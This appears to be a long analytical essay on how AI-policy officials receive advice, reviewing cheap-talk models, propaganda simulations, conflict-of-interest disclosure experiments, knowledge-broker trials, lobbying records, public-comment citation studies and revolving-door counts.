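Suppose that n advisers each estimate the same quantity. Each estimate has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If the errors are unrelated, ρ is zero, and four advisers cut the variance by 75%. If ρ is 0.6, the part in brackets is 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7, so four advisers cut the variance by only 30%. At that ρ, no number of advisers can cut it by more than 40%, which is less than the 50% cut from two advisers with unrelated errors.

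The 0.6 is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured the correlation for advisers on AI. But the correlation is unlikely to be zero for advisers who rely on the same laboratory contact.

Who the official adds next matters more than how many advisers she already has. A fifth from the same circle would lower the variance of a plain average from 0.7σ² to 0.68σ². An outsider who is no more accurate than the others, but whose errors are unrelated to theirs, would lower it to about 0.49σ².

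This assumes that the estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. If everyone in the circle overestimates what AI systems can do by the same amount, averaging their estimates does not reduce the error.

Agreement within a circle is also weaker evidence when its members share an interest. In another example from the appendix by Ambrus and colleagues, the engineer speaks to two brokers at once, each with the damaging bias of 0.8, and both report to the official. If their reports disagree, she assumes that θ is zero and requires no testing, which is the outcome both brokers least want. Each therefore reports truthfully as long as he expects the other to do so, and the official receives information that a single broker would have destroyed. But when the engineer says "low", both brokers would gain by agreeing beforehand to say "high", and brokers who meet regularly could make such an agreement.

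### Earning trust and spending it

In these models the official knows the adviser's bias, but in practice she often has to judge it from his past behavior. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) considers someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. That person becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. Even a hostile adviser therefore has a reason to be accurate for a while, though at some point he may gain more by using the official's trust to mislead her.

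In an invented example, an official thinks there is an 80% chance that her adviser shares her aims and a 20% chance that he secretly serves someone else. She faces a minor decision this year and a major one next year, and she will find out whether his first advice was right before she asks for more. A lie would gain a disloyal adviser 1 unit on the minor decision and 10 on the major one. If he lies now, she will stop listening and he will lose the chance to gain the 10, so he tells the truth this year and lies next year.

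The loyal adviser also tells the truth this year. Since either type of adviser would have given accurate advice, receiving it shouldn't change the official's estimate of an 80% chance that hers is loyal. If the minor decision had been tempting enough that a disloyal adviser would have lied half the time, accurate advice would have raised her estimate to about 89%. A good record is evidence of loyalty only to the extent that the adviser had something to gain by lying. Ten accurate explanations of how language models work are weak evidence of how an adviser will behave when the official asks whether to regulate the company in which he has shares.

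Sobel's theory suggests that the official should seek another opinion on the decisions with the highest stakes, although a trusted adviser may find the request most insulting then. It doesn't justify distrusting everyone with a good record. The official has had a year of accurate advice even if the adviser is disloyal, and Sobel offers the theory partly as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts.

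The disloyal adviser stays honest because he expects future dealings, and a fellow on a short placement may have few of those with any one office. But if the fellow hopes to work in the same city for twenty years, he has a reputation to protect with many other people, provided they would hear about a lie.

Concern for reputation can also make an honest adviser less useful. Suppose she sees a surprising test result that favours her former employer. If she reports it, officials may conclude that she still serves the company's interests and discount whatever she tells them later. She may therefore keep quiet, and the officials will miss a true and important result.

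### Misleading officials with true results

An adviser can mislead without lying. In 1954 the American tobacco industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that stressed favourable research on smoking and questioned the rest. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) used computer simulations to test how well such selective sharing can work when every result the adviser shares is real.

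The simulated scientists have two options. Everyone knows that option A succeeds half the time. Option B is slightly better, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. In AI policy, A might be an established safeguard and B a new one. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, those who favour B test it a fixed number of times, share the results with their neighbours in the network, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policymakers run no tests. They begin sceptical of B, listen to some of the scientists, and update their beliefs in the same way.

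Weatherall and colleagues then add a propagandist, who sees every scientist's results and passes only the ones that favour A to the policymakers. In many of the simulations, the scientists correctly settle on B while the policymakers become almost certain that A is better.

This works because small studies of small differences often give misleading results. If B succeeds 55% of the time, then in about 26% of ten-trial studies it will succeed in fewer than half the trials. With twenty scientists testing B, the propagandist has about five misleading results to share in each round. With 100 trials per study, the proportion of misleading studies falls to about 13%, and with 1,000 it is below 0.1%. In the simulations, large studies leave the propagandist with almost nothing to use. A bigger difference between the options has a similar effect.

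Policymakers also do better when they hear directly from a larger share of the scientists. Adding more scientists generally doesn't help if each policymaker still listens to the same number, because the extra research mostly gives the propagandist more misleading results to choose from. A long scientific debate can also hurt when the propagandist has more influence than the scientists, because it gives the propagandist more time.

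In another version, the propagandist runs his own studies and publishes only those that favour A. His best strategy is to make each study as small as possible. If he can run 1,000 trials, he could make each one a separate study and publish only those in which B failed. If B's true success rate is 55%, he would publish about 450 studies, and B would appear never to have worked.

An adviser who doesn't mean to mislead can have a similar but milder effect. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who, to be fair, reports one result for each side in every round. The policymakers in this version get all their information from the journalist, like an official who relies on a single broker. The policymakers came to accept B more slowly than they otherwise would have.

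Weatherall and colleagues describe the policymakers as updating rationally on all the evidence available to them. This is true in a limited sense, since the policymakers ignore how the propagandist chose the results. An official who knew there had been twenty tests and heard about five that favoured the old safeguard could work out that the other fifteen did not. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the official knows which way her adviser leans, allows for it, and ends up less informed but not deceived. The simulated policymakers don't allow for the propagandist's bias, and end up confident and wrong. A real official could be in either position with the same adviser, depending on whether she knows about his interest and thinks to ask how many tests were run.

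### Where the assumptions fit AI policy badly

Ambrus and colleagues concede that the biases of real advisers are unlikely to be perfectly known, and they show that one of their results still holds when there is a small amount of uncertainty about those biases. In AI policy the uncertainty is often large. A value of b can't be calculated from the shares listed on an adviser's disclosure form, and the form won't include a job that he hopes to get next year. Laboratory experiments can test whether people correct sensibly for an interest once they learn of it.

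Most of these models also assume that the adviser knows the truth and decides how much of it to tell. But nobody knows how dangerous next year's AI systems will be. An adviser who has spent ten years at an AI laboratory may sincerely underestimate the danger, and one who has spent ten years worrying about it may sincerely overestimate it. In the models, removing an adviser's bias would lead him to tell the whole truth, but a sincere adviser might give the same advice even after selling his shares, because he already believes it.

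The theory of credibility depends on the official finding out whether earlier advice was right. She can find out whether a model passed a test. But if an adviser warns that a model could help someone attack a power grid, the government restricts the model, and no attack follows, she learns very little about whether the warning was right. Advisers on the gravest risks may therefore have the fewest chances to earn or lose credibility.

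In some respects AI policy is better placed than the models suggest. Cheap talk is by definition impossible to check, but an official with access to an AI model and a competent testing team can check some claims about it within days. AI tests can also include thousands of trials at little cost, which should make chance results like those in the simulations rare. Results still vary with the choice of questions, the safeguards switched on and how hard the testers tried to make the AI model fail. A selective adviser could choose among set-ups instead of among lucky samples, and running more trials would not prevent that. The simulated scientists also test the same two options throughout, while AI companies replace their models every few months, so evidence may be out of date before enough has built up.

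In all these models, the official already knows what she has to decide. But many congressional offices, as Hammond's visitors show, know only that they want to do something about AI. A broker who turns that wish into a question about testing, rather than liability or jobs, has influenced the outcome before giving any advice that counts as a message in the models.

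## Experiments on relayed messages, disclosed interests and paid go-betweens

In experiments, people often fail to pass on a message intact when they want to, or to allow correctly for an adviser's interest when they know about it. The models of advice assume that brokers and officials don't make these mistakes. Field trials in health departments, the US Congress and Brazilian town halls have tested whether officials use more research when someone has the job of bringing it to them. These experiments concern household chemicals, jars of coins, child health and local taxes, so how far they apply to AI policy is a matter of judgement.

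### Passing a warning from person to person

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) studied what happens to information about a risk as people retell it. The subject was triclosan, a widely used antibacterial agent whose safety is disputed. In each of 15 groups, one participant spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about it and then discussed it with a second participant, without notes, a script or a time limit. The second participant then talked to a third, and so on for up to ten people. The participants knew little about triclosan beforehand, and they all received the same 15 euros, so none of them stood to gain by slanting the story.

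The researchers found 61 separate pieces of information in the conversations. In one typical chain, the first reader mentioned 30 of them. The second person passed on 13, and only three reached the last listener, all distorted. People along the chain also added seven items, two of which reached the last listener.

Losses were heaviest at the start of the chains. After the first two positions, each item had about a one in five chance of being lost at each step, and no category of information was significantly more likely to survive than another. The early losses matter most for AI policy, where a finding may pass only from an engineer to a broker and from the broker to an official. For example, the broker could forget the engineer's remark that the testers had switched off a model's safeguards.

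The conversations also diverged between chains. On average, 53% of the items in one chain's first conversation were missing from another's, and by the tenth conversation the figure was 87%. One group ended up discussing Greenpeace protests and another breast-feeding. Two officials briefed through separate chains like these could hear very different accounts of the same chemical.

Alarming statements lasted longer than reassuring ones. In the curves Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data, the tenth conversation contained about 24% as many alarming statements as the first, but only 11% as many reassuring ones. Speakers who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to drop reassuring statements and add alarming ones, while less worried speakers tended to do the opposite. The correlation was only 0.25, so a speaker's opinion explains a small part of what they changed.

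Listeners' earlier opinions also mattered. Listeners usually became more worried when a message was more alarming than their earlier opinion (correlation 0.55). Part of this correlation may be an artefact. The researchers couldn't ask people's opinion of a chemical they had never heard of, so they asked about chemicals in food and cosmetics instead. They then subtracted this rating from both the listener's final opinion and the tone of the message, so any error in the rating would push both differences in the same direction and make the message's influence look stronger than it was.

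Moussaïd and colleagues also simulated longer chains. When everyone in a chain started out worried, a perfectly balanced message gradually became alarming and left them as worried as before. A group of like-minded advisers could unintentionally do the same to a balanced test report.

The experiment has no comparison group that received the articles along with the conversation. A broker can take notes and forward the original paper, and one who knows the subject may be better at telling which details matter. The slant may also vary with circumstances. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, a later study, found the effect described in its title. The triclosan chains are best read as evidence of what happens when a busy person with no stake in the matter relies on memory, as probably happens in a fair number of briefings.

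### Advisers who disclose an interest

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether people correct for a disclosed conflict as well as the official in the cheap-talk models does. Participants acting as estimators guessed how much money was in a jar of coins, with help from advisers who had a better look at it. Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and some of these advisers had to disclose that incentive. According to *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, a trade-press account, the experiment involved 146 students and six jars worth between $10.01 and $27.06, and estimators had ten seconds to look at each jar.

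Cain and colleagues found that people generally did not discount biased advice as much as they should have, even when they knew about the conflict of interest. Disclosure could also make the advice more biased. Advisers who have disclosed a conflict may feel morally free to exaggerate because listeners can no longer complain of being deceived. They may also inflate their figures because they expect listeners to discount them.

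Suppose an adviser with shares in a testing company privately thinks that a government testing programme should cost $10 million. If he keeps quiet about the shares, he says $12 million, and the official trims this to $11 million out of ordinary caution. If he discloses them, he says $16 million. The official, now suspicious, takes off $3 million and arrives at $13 million. She has tripled her discount, but her error has also tripled. (The figures are invented, but this is how disclosure can hurt the person it is supposed to protect.)

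She might discount too little because, as Don Moore, one of the experimenters, pointed out in the trade-press account, people may guess that an outside relationship influences an expert but have great difficulty judging by how much. He thought the results supported eliminating conflicts as well as disclosing them.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined the mechanisms separately. Two studies looked at strategic exaggeration and moral licensing, and a third at when disclosure backfires. Disclosure leaves the listener worse off when their extra scepticism is too weak to offset the adviser's extra bias, so the harm depends on how both people behave.

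A listener who becomes more suspicious may still not feel free to act on the suspicion. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, discuss a "burden of disclosure". Someone who hears about an adviser's interest may trust the advice less and yet feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing now looks like an accusation. A junior official who has just heard a famous investor declare his holdings might well feel this pressure.

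Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these results often come from experiments in which disclosure makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Outside the laboratory, an adviser with a conflict of interest may be sincere, so an official cannot infer from a disclosure that the adviser's claim is false.

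Critics of the original findings reply that real advisers face feedback, sanctions and professional norms, unlike a student advising a stranger about coins. Cain and Banker acknowledge the argument but still consider disclosed conflicts dangerous in fields such as medicine. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy test part of the critics' argument by giving advisers in a coin-jar experiment a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. The finding about competition is less reassuring for an official with only one broker, because that broker has no competitors.

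These results are not a good argument for keeping interests secret. If the adviser in the example had hidden his shares, the official would have had no particular reason to look for a second opinion. The experiments test only how disclosure affects the adviser and the listener. A public disclosure also reaches journalists, rival companies and auditors, who may have more time than the official to check whether the advice was slanted. But the results undermine the idea that declaring an interest, or receiving an ethics waiver for it, deals with the adviser's bias.

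### A paid broker in Canadian health departments

*A randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of knowledge translation and exchange* (Dobbins, Hanna and colleagues, 2009) tested whether knowledge brokers worked. Canadian health organisations were already hiring them on little more than anecdotal evidence. The researchers invited all 141 public health departments in Canada, and 108 agreed to take part. The trial focused on promoting healthy body weight in children, a subject on which seven sound systematic reviews were available.

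Each of three groups had 36 departments, assigned at random. The first had an online registry of reviews with short summaries. The second had the registry and a weekly email for seven weeks, each linking to one review and its summary. The third had the registry, the emails and a broker, who contacted each department at least monthly, offered a visit of a day or two, ran workshops and helped staff work the evidence into local plans. *A description of a knowledge broker role* (Dobbins, Robeson and colleagues, 2009) describes the job as linking researchers with the people who use their work, partly by helping each understand the other's goals and culture.

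The main outcome was how far staff thought research had influenced a recent decision, on a scale from one to seven. All three groups improved a little over the year, with no significant difference between them. The second outcome was how many of eleven policies and practices with good evidence behind them each department had in place. The trial's estimates imply these averages:

| What the department received | Before | After |
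|---|---|---|
| Registry | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Registry and emails | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Registry, emails and broker | 6.5 | 6.1 |

The departments that received emails and the registry but no broker gained about 1.7 policies relative to those with the registry alone (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.0). Those with a broker showed no significant change. The email group started about one policy behind the registry group and finished only about 0.7 ahead, so some of its gain may have been catching up.

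Departments with a broker did worse than those without one, even though both groups received the same emails. Dobbins and colleagues suggest that the broker's many activities may have diluted the message, or that staff put off decisions while they spent the year learning to appraise evidence. The broker, one full-time person, served 30 departments and so had about eight working days a year for each, including preparation. About 15% of the departments did not engage with the broker at all, and a similar share engaged only to a limited extent.

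The results also varied with how much a department already valued research. Among departments where staff valued it relatively little, those with a broker improved most. Among departments where staff valued it highly, the emails worked well and those with a broker seemed to get worse. This pattern is weak grounds for deciding where to hire brokers, because it comes from a subgroup analysis of a trial whose main result was null. It is plausible, though, since people who already want evidence may mainly need someone to send it to them.

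Supplee (2024) cites the subgroup result in *Will AI Replace Knowledge Brokers?*, a post for the US government's Administration for Children and Families. She describes the broker as key in departments with a weaker research culture and reports that the emails worked best in those with a strong one, but does not mention that the broker had no significant effect overall. The omission is understandable in a short blog post, though it favours her argument that brokers will remain necessary.

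The data have other weaknesses. Only one person answered for each department, and that person may not have known about every programme. By the follow-up, 20 of the 108 departments had dropped out, and in 30% of departments a different person answered the second survey. Paula Robeson, who provided the brokering, is also a co-author of the paper, although any bias this created did not produce a flattering result.

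The trial is better evidence of what a broker adds to a good written summary than of the effects of relying on a sole broker. Every department could read the same seven reviews, and would still have had access to them if the broker had resigned.

### Introducing researchers to congressional offices

The Canadian broker mostly carried evidence to officials. The Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme at Pennsylvania State University, instead tries to connect researchers with legislators' offices, much like Obstfeld's "third who joins". It prepares researchers to work with policymakers and assesses what evidence policymakers need. According to *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, in Issues in Science and Technology, a pilot led to more connections and more requests for evidence, but did not show that legislators used research more.

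In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) report a randomised trial of an outreach programme on child and family policy during the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021). They randomly assigned both researchers and congressional offices to the programme or to a control group. Afterwards, offices in the programme reported that research was more valuable for understanding issues than control offices did. Crowley and colleagues conclude that formal outreach could change how Congress uses research.

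Offices were assigned at random, so an existing liking for research is unlikely to explain the result. But an office's opinion of research is a subjective measure. Staff who had several helpful meetings with a professor may rate research more highly because they liked the professor. They could also value research more but understand a particular finding less well, for instance if the professor left out conflicting studies. The trial compared offices with and without the programme, so it does not show whether introductions work better than a broker who keeps passing messages between the two sides.

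Supplee reports hearing from Taylor Scott, her co-author on the trial, that the Penn State group had tested tailored emails against more intensive partnerships, and that meetings were associated with more use of research. This seems to conflict with the Canadian result, but the two may be compatible, because a meeting with a researcher about an office's own bill is different from a monthly call from a broker shared among thirty departments. Supplee's account is second-hand and gives no numbers.

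She uses it to argue that generative AI will not replace human brokers, because officials need trusted relationships and help applying findings to their own circumstances. She sees a use for AI in summarising research, and describes a chatbot under development at the Pan-Africa Center for Evidence that would refer some questions to a human broker. This is an official's opinion rather than a trial result, and it dates from December 2024, when AI systems were much weaker. A language model that summarised a paper for an official would also be an intermediary, and could drop a caveat as easily as the people in the triclosan chains did.

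### Telling mayors about the research directly

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when political leaders hear about research without a standing broker. The study took place in Brazil, which has more than 5,500 municipalities, whose elected mayors have considerable power over local policy. At a convention in 2016, the researchers randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors to invite to an information session and did not invite the other 937.

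In a 45-minute session, an experienced local instructor explained that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes on time, described the studies behind this claim and answered questions. Mayors left with a short written brief. Of the mayors invited, 37.9% attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders.

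About 32% of control municipalities sent reminder letters to taxpayers. Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending the session raised this share by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 21 points, so the true effect could be large or negligible. Tax officials' answers gave almost the same estimate as the mayors', which makes it less likely that mayors were telling interviewers what they wanted to hear. Attendance also brought beliefs about the letters' effect closer to the figure the instructor had given, even among tax officials who had not been at the session.

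Reminder letters are cheap, simple and uncontroversial. Hjort and colleagues concede that mayors may have responded more to the idea of sending letters than to the evidence, and that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. The 45-minute session also still involved an intermediary, who chose and simplified the studies, and a municipal association that the mayors already trusted helped organise it. Officials who hear about research "directly" usually still depend on someone else to choose which research to mention.

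In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, to estimate how much an early-childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. The officials could then give up lottery tickets for a trip to the United States in exchange for the results of a real study. On average they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36, under certain assumptions about the tickets' value. Those who saw the results generally moved their estimates towards them, though about a quarter did not change their estimates. On average, they did not favour results that confirmed what they already thought.

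The officials gave larger studies more weight, but not nearly enough. A study in Colombia had 10.9 times as many participants as one in Jamaica, so under standard statistical assumptions its weight relative to the official's prior opinion should have been 10.9 times as great. It was 1.8 times as great. For two American studies, the ratio should have been 37.9 and was 5.4. An official who makes this mistake is easy to mislead with the selective sharing of small studies that Weatherall and colleagues simulated. In AI policy, a broker could, perhaps unintentionally, lead officials to give an anecdote about one alarming chatbot conversation almost as much weight as a test with ten thousand trials.

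### How far the results apply to AI policy

The mayors are the closest match to senior officials deciding on AI, and they seem to have been more open to evidence than cynics about politicians might expect. The triclosan participants are less like AI brokers, who know their subject, but they resemble the many officials who are learning about a technical risk for the first time. Expertise could also make a broker's account less accurate, because an expert with firm views on AI risk has more material to select from and may be more convincing when she leaves something out.

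The difference in stakes is harder to adjust for, because it could make the bias in real advice either larger or smaller than in the laboratory. An adviser in a coin-jar experiment can earn a few dollars by exaggerating, whereas a decision on AI regulation could change the value of a real adviser's shares by millions. Larger sums increase the temptation to exaggerate, but they also give rivals and reporters a reason to check the advice. An official may take more care over a national security decision than a student takes over a jar of coins, but she can't compare her estimate with the right answer at the end of the session.

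A real adviser who deals with the same people repeatedly should be more careful than a stranger in a coin-jar experiment, but only about claims that someone can later check. Claims about a confidential test are harder to check.

Secrecy also limits what officials can learn from the Canadian and Brazilian results. In both countries, the researchers had published studies to summarise, so they could bypass a broker with an email or a short talk. AI researchers who have published their tests could easily try this by sending the relevant committee a short summary, with the original attached, while it is still drafting the bill. But an official who needs to know about an unreleased model may have only the account of someone the company has allowed to see it.

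The field trials also measured whether officials valued or used research, not whether a broker with something to gain had slanted it. The disclosure experiments studied slanted advice, but between strangers guessing the value of coins in a jar. A more direct test would give congressional staff a broker's summary of a published AI evaluation, and give a randomly chosen half the evaluation as well. The researchers could vary whether the broker had a declared interest, then ask everyone how many trials the evaluation included and whether the safeguards were on.

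## Records and surveys: lobbyists, citations and whom officials trust

Lobbying firms in the United States must report what each client pays them, and federal agencies post most of the comments they receive on proposed rules. These records cover working advisers with a lot of money at stake, which experiments with a jar of coins cannot reproduce. But nobody assigned the advisers to their jobs at random, and the records don't measure whether their advice was true.

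### What clients pay lobbyists for

A company that hires a former Senate staff member as a lobbyist could be paying for knowledge of a subject, knowledge of how Congress works or a connection to a senator. The same person usually offers all three. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) isolated the value of the connection by looking at what happens when the senator leaves office, which removes the connection but not the lobbyist's knowledge.

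On average, the lobbyists' revenue fell by 24%. In a working-paper version, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues estimated the loss at about $182,000 a year for a typical former staff member. The drop came within six months of the senator's departure, and revenue did not recover.

They used lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008 to compare former staff members who had become lobbyists, setting those whose politicians had left office against those whose politicians were still serving. They compared lobbyists within each party and chamber, so that a bad year for Republicans would not be mistaken for the effect of losing one Republican senator. About half the departures were retirements, and most of the others were election defeats. The Senate result depends on a fairly small group of 88 lobbyists, but the drop does not continue an earlier decline.

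Connections to powerful politicians were worth more to lobbyists. Lobbyists connected to departing members of the main tax and spending committees lost a lot of revenue, while those whose departing politicians sat on none of these committees had no statistically detectable loss.

The lost revenue suggests that clients pay for access, though some of it may have been payment for information. Someone who has worked for a senator for six years knows which arguments persuade her, and this knowledge is worth little once the senator retires. The remaining 76% of revenue isn't all payment for expertise either, since the lobbyists probably had other friends in Congress whom the study did not count.

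In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) studied politicians who stayed in Congress but changed committees, and found that lobbyists tended to follow the politicians they knew. If a senator moved from a health committee to one that oversees AI, for example, a lobbyist who had spent years on drug patents might begin to lobby on AI. Bertrand and colleagues also found a group of experts whom politicians of both parties listen to, so expertise has some value, but connections brought the more consistent financial reward. Their 2011 working paper made the stronger claim that the premium for connections was "considerably larger" than the one for expertise.

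A lobbyist's fee is therefore a poor guide to what the lobbyist knows. Clients who want to influence AI policy can hire lobbyists with either kind of background. Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts* identifies two small firms that are now among the leaders in the field. One is run by a former Google antitrust lawyer who also handled the company's relations with Congress, and the other by a retired congressman from Virginia.

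Blanes i Vidal and colleagues studied only lobbyists at firms that work for several clients, because researchers can't tell from a company's lobbying budget what any one employee is worth to it. Many people who explain AI to officials work directly for AI companies, and others are fellows or professors who don't lobby. Nobody has a comparable estimate of what either group's connections are worth.

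### Connections that lapse

A lobbyist's connection to a senator ends on a known date when the senator retires, but most connections between groups lapse with less notice. In *Bridge Decay* (2002), Burt studied bridges, meaning relationships between people with no mutual contacts, among bankers in a large financial organisation over four years. Nine in ten bridges were gone a year later. Bankers with more experience of such relationships lost them more slowly.

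At that rate, an adviser who left an AI laboratory with twenty close contacts there would have two left after a year. The rate for AI advisers could easily be lower. Burt's data covered only whom the bankers worked with each year, so a lapsed tie may mean only that a project had ended, and the two people might still be in touch. Still, an official who chooses an adviser for her contacts at a laboratory should probably ask when she last spoke to them.

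### Government brokers that take no public stand

Fernandez and Gould's *A Dilemma of State Power* (1994) applies their scheme of brokerage roles to organisations involved in US health policy. Government bodies in some of these roles gained influence only if they took no public stand on policy. The dilemma in the title is that an agency both sides accept as a neutral go-between can shape what happens, but may lose that acceptance if it openly argues for an outcome.

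A government centre that tests AI models could face the same problem. If it publicly supported compulsory testing, companies might tell it less, and legislators who opposed the idea might discount its results. If it said nothing, legislators might never learn what its testers thought should be done about the results.

The health study measured an organisation's influence by whether others in the field considered it influential. An agency already considered influential may have less need to take public stands, which would produce the same pattern. Public silence also doesn't show that an agency is neutral, because it could decline to comment on a bill and still press for it in private, as Pielke's stealth advocate would.

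### What commenters cite to AI regulators

Before a US agency issues a rule, it generally has to invite and consider written comments from the public, so a researcher with no contacts in Washington can reach officials without a broker. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines what evidence people supply in comments about AI.

They collected comments from 40 federal dockets, the public files for proposed rules or requests for information, at ten agencies. (One of their statistical models lists only 26 dockets.) They obtained 13,698 comments and removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They also removed copies from mass campaigns and files without usable text, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the citations. In a test on 101 hand-annotated comments, the model found between 81% and 90%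 of the citations, depending on the format, and about a fifth of what it extracted was wrong.

The table shows how many citations each type of commenter supplied relative to a business comment of the same length.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Business | 1 | 1 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 |
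| Civil society organisation | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| University | 2.4 | about 8 |

A business comment of average length has about four citations, compared with nearly ten for a university comment of the same length. Businesses and trade associations do not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, in their citations of research articles, and the figure for government bodies is very uncertain (95% confidence interval about 2 to 14). Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with companies sending comments based on informal sources and associations dealing with agencies in legal terms.

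Preprints, papers posted before peer review, made up 41.9% of the citations to research. After Tran and colleagues adjusted for comment length and for repeated comments by the same organisation, no type of commenter relied on preprints significantly more than another. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 43.5% later passed peer review, and some of the others were too recent to have had much chance to. AI moves so fast that an official who waited for peer review would often be reading about obsolete models. If she uses preprints instead, she or someone she trusts has to do the checking that a journal's reviewers have not yet done.

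Commenters also cite themselves. Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited work by their own organisation at least once, but 38 of them made 54.8% of all self-citations, about 55 each. The other self-citers averaged about four. The 38 include 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions. When one organisation submits its own report to several dockets, an official who notices the same finding in each might mistake the repetition for agreement.

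Businesses are not especially likely to cite their own research. Of the research papers they cited, 15.6% were their own, compared with 40.3% for universities. These figures, from Tran and colleagues, contradict the statement in their discussion that business commenters most often refer to their own research. Businesses stand out instead for how often their self-citations were to preprints, at 64.1% compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 self-citations, and Tran and colleagues offer the difference as a lead for further research.

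### Why the comments alone may not capture regulators

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain enough control over their regulator's decisions to turn the rules to their own benefit. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a version called information capture, in which well-resourced participants gain an advantage over everyone else by submitting large amounts of technical material. AI companies seem well placed to do this because they know the most about their own systems.

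If AI companies were using public comments for information capture, their comments should contain more technical evidence than other people's. Tran and colleagues found that they contain less, and conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments *alone* (their emphasis) are a means of information capture. They also point out that AI companies have great advantages over other groups in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media. Executives who can explain their company's position to officials in person may not need to cite evidence in public comments.

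Citations are not a good measure of information, which makes the result less convincing. A company could describe tests of its own model in detail without citing anything. If it cites a safety report on its own website, the report will probably count as a website and not as research. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their website category, the largest of the four, could contain anything from technical reports to company blog posts. They also did not examine why commenters cited each source, so a paper cited as proof counts the same as one cited to dismiss it.

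Tran and colleagues also interpret the counts through Pielke's typology. They say that civil society organisations act as honest brokers because they cite many kinds of source, while businesses act as issue advocates. This seems too generous to the civil society organisations. A campaign group could cite fifty papers, laws and news articles, all in support of a ban, and a company could set out four fair options without citing anything. The study did not record which options the comments endorsed, and Tran and colleagues say that their measures are only indicators of a commenter's capacity to broaden the evidence. Yet they also call the business results "clear evidence" of issue advocacy.

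It is also uncertain how much agencies act on the comments they receive. According to Tran and colleagues, early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence through comments, while later ones with more data found that they did. Love (2026), whose work they summarise, analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it did not change the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court. A final rule may therefore cite a company's comments many times without having been changed by them.

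### Research that only one party cites

Officials may read a lot of research but little of the same research. Tran and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Furnas, LaPira and Wang, which examined the scientific literature that congressional committees and think tanks use. Only 5% of the papers they cited were cited by both the Democratic and the Republican side.

Part of this gap exists because a paper that appears in only one policy document can't have been cited by both sides, and many papers probably appear only once. The parties also care about different subjects, and a committee that changes hands may hold hearings on different problems. So the 5% figure is weak evidence that the two sides disagree about what the science shows. The study was also not specifically about AI. But the figure does suggest that a legislator who hears about research only through her own party's advisers will miss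 most of what the other party's advisers are reading.

An adviser whom both parties trust could help. The experts in Bertrand and colleagues' study show that such people exist among lobbyists. But if there are only a few, both parties may rely on the same person to tell them what evidence the other side has, and neither will be well placed to notice a mistake.

### A count of former officials at AI companies

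Officials also take their knowledge of government to AI companies. Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists 98 senior members of the Biden administration who had joined the AI industry by 3 August 2026. The group's newsletter *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), published nine days later, put the total at over 100, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta.

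Revolving Door Project is an advocacy group that openly wants a future Democratic administration to keep such people out of senior posts, particularly those dealing with AI policy or government purchasing. It calls its separate list of people behind the Trump administration's AI policy the "AI Villains Tracker". The group's aim gives it a reason to find as many names as it can. That does not make the names wrong, and the group publishes its rules, so readers can judge what the total means.

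The rules are broad. The group sets no fixed grade for seniority and judges it by officials' titles and the scope of their work. Its examples range from a principal deputy assistant secretary of defense to a policy adviser in an office at the Department of Homeland Security. Qualifying organizations include companies whose business depends significantly on AI, lobbying groups, consultancies with clients in the AI industry and venture capital firms that prominently invest in AI start-ups. The group counts board members as well as employees.

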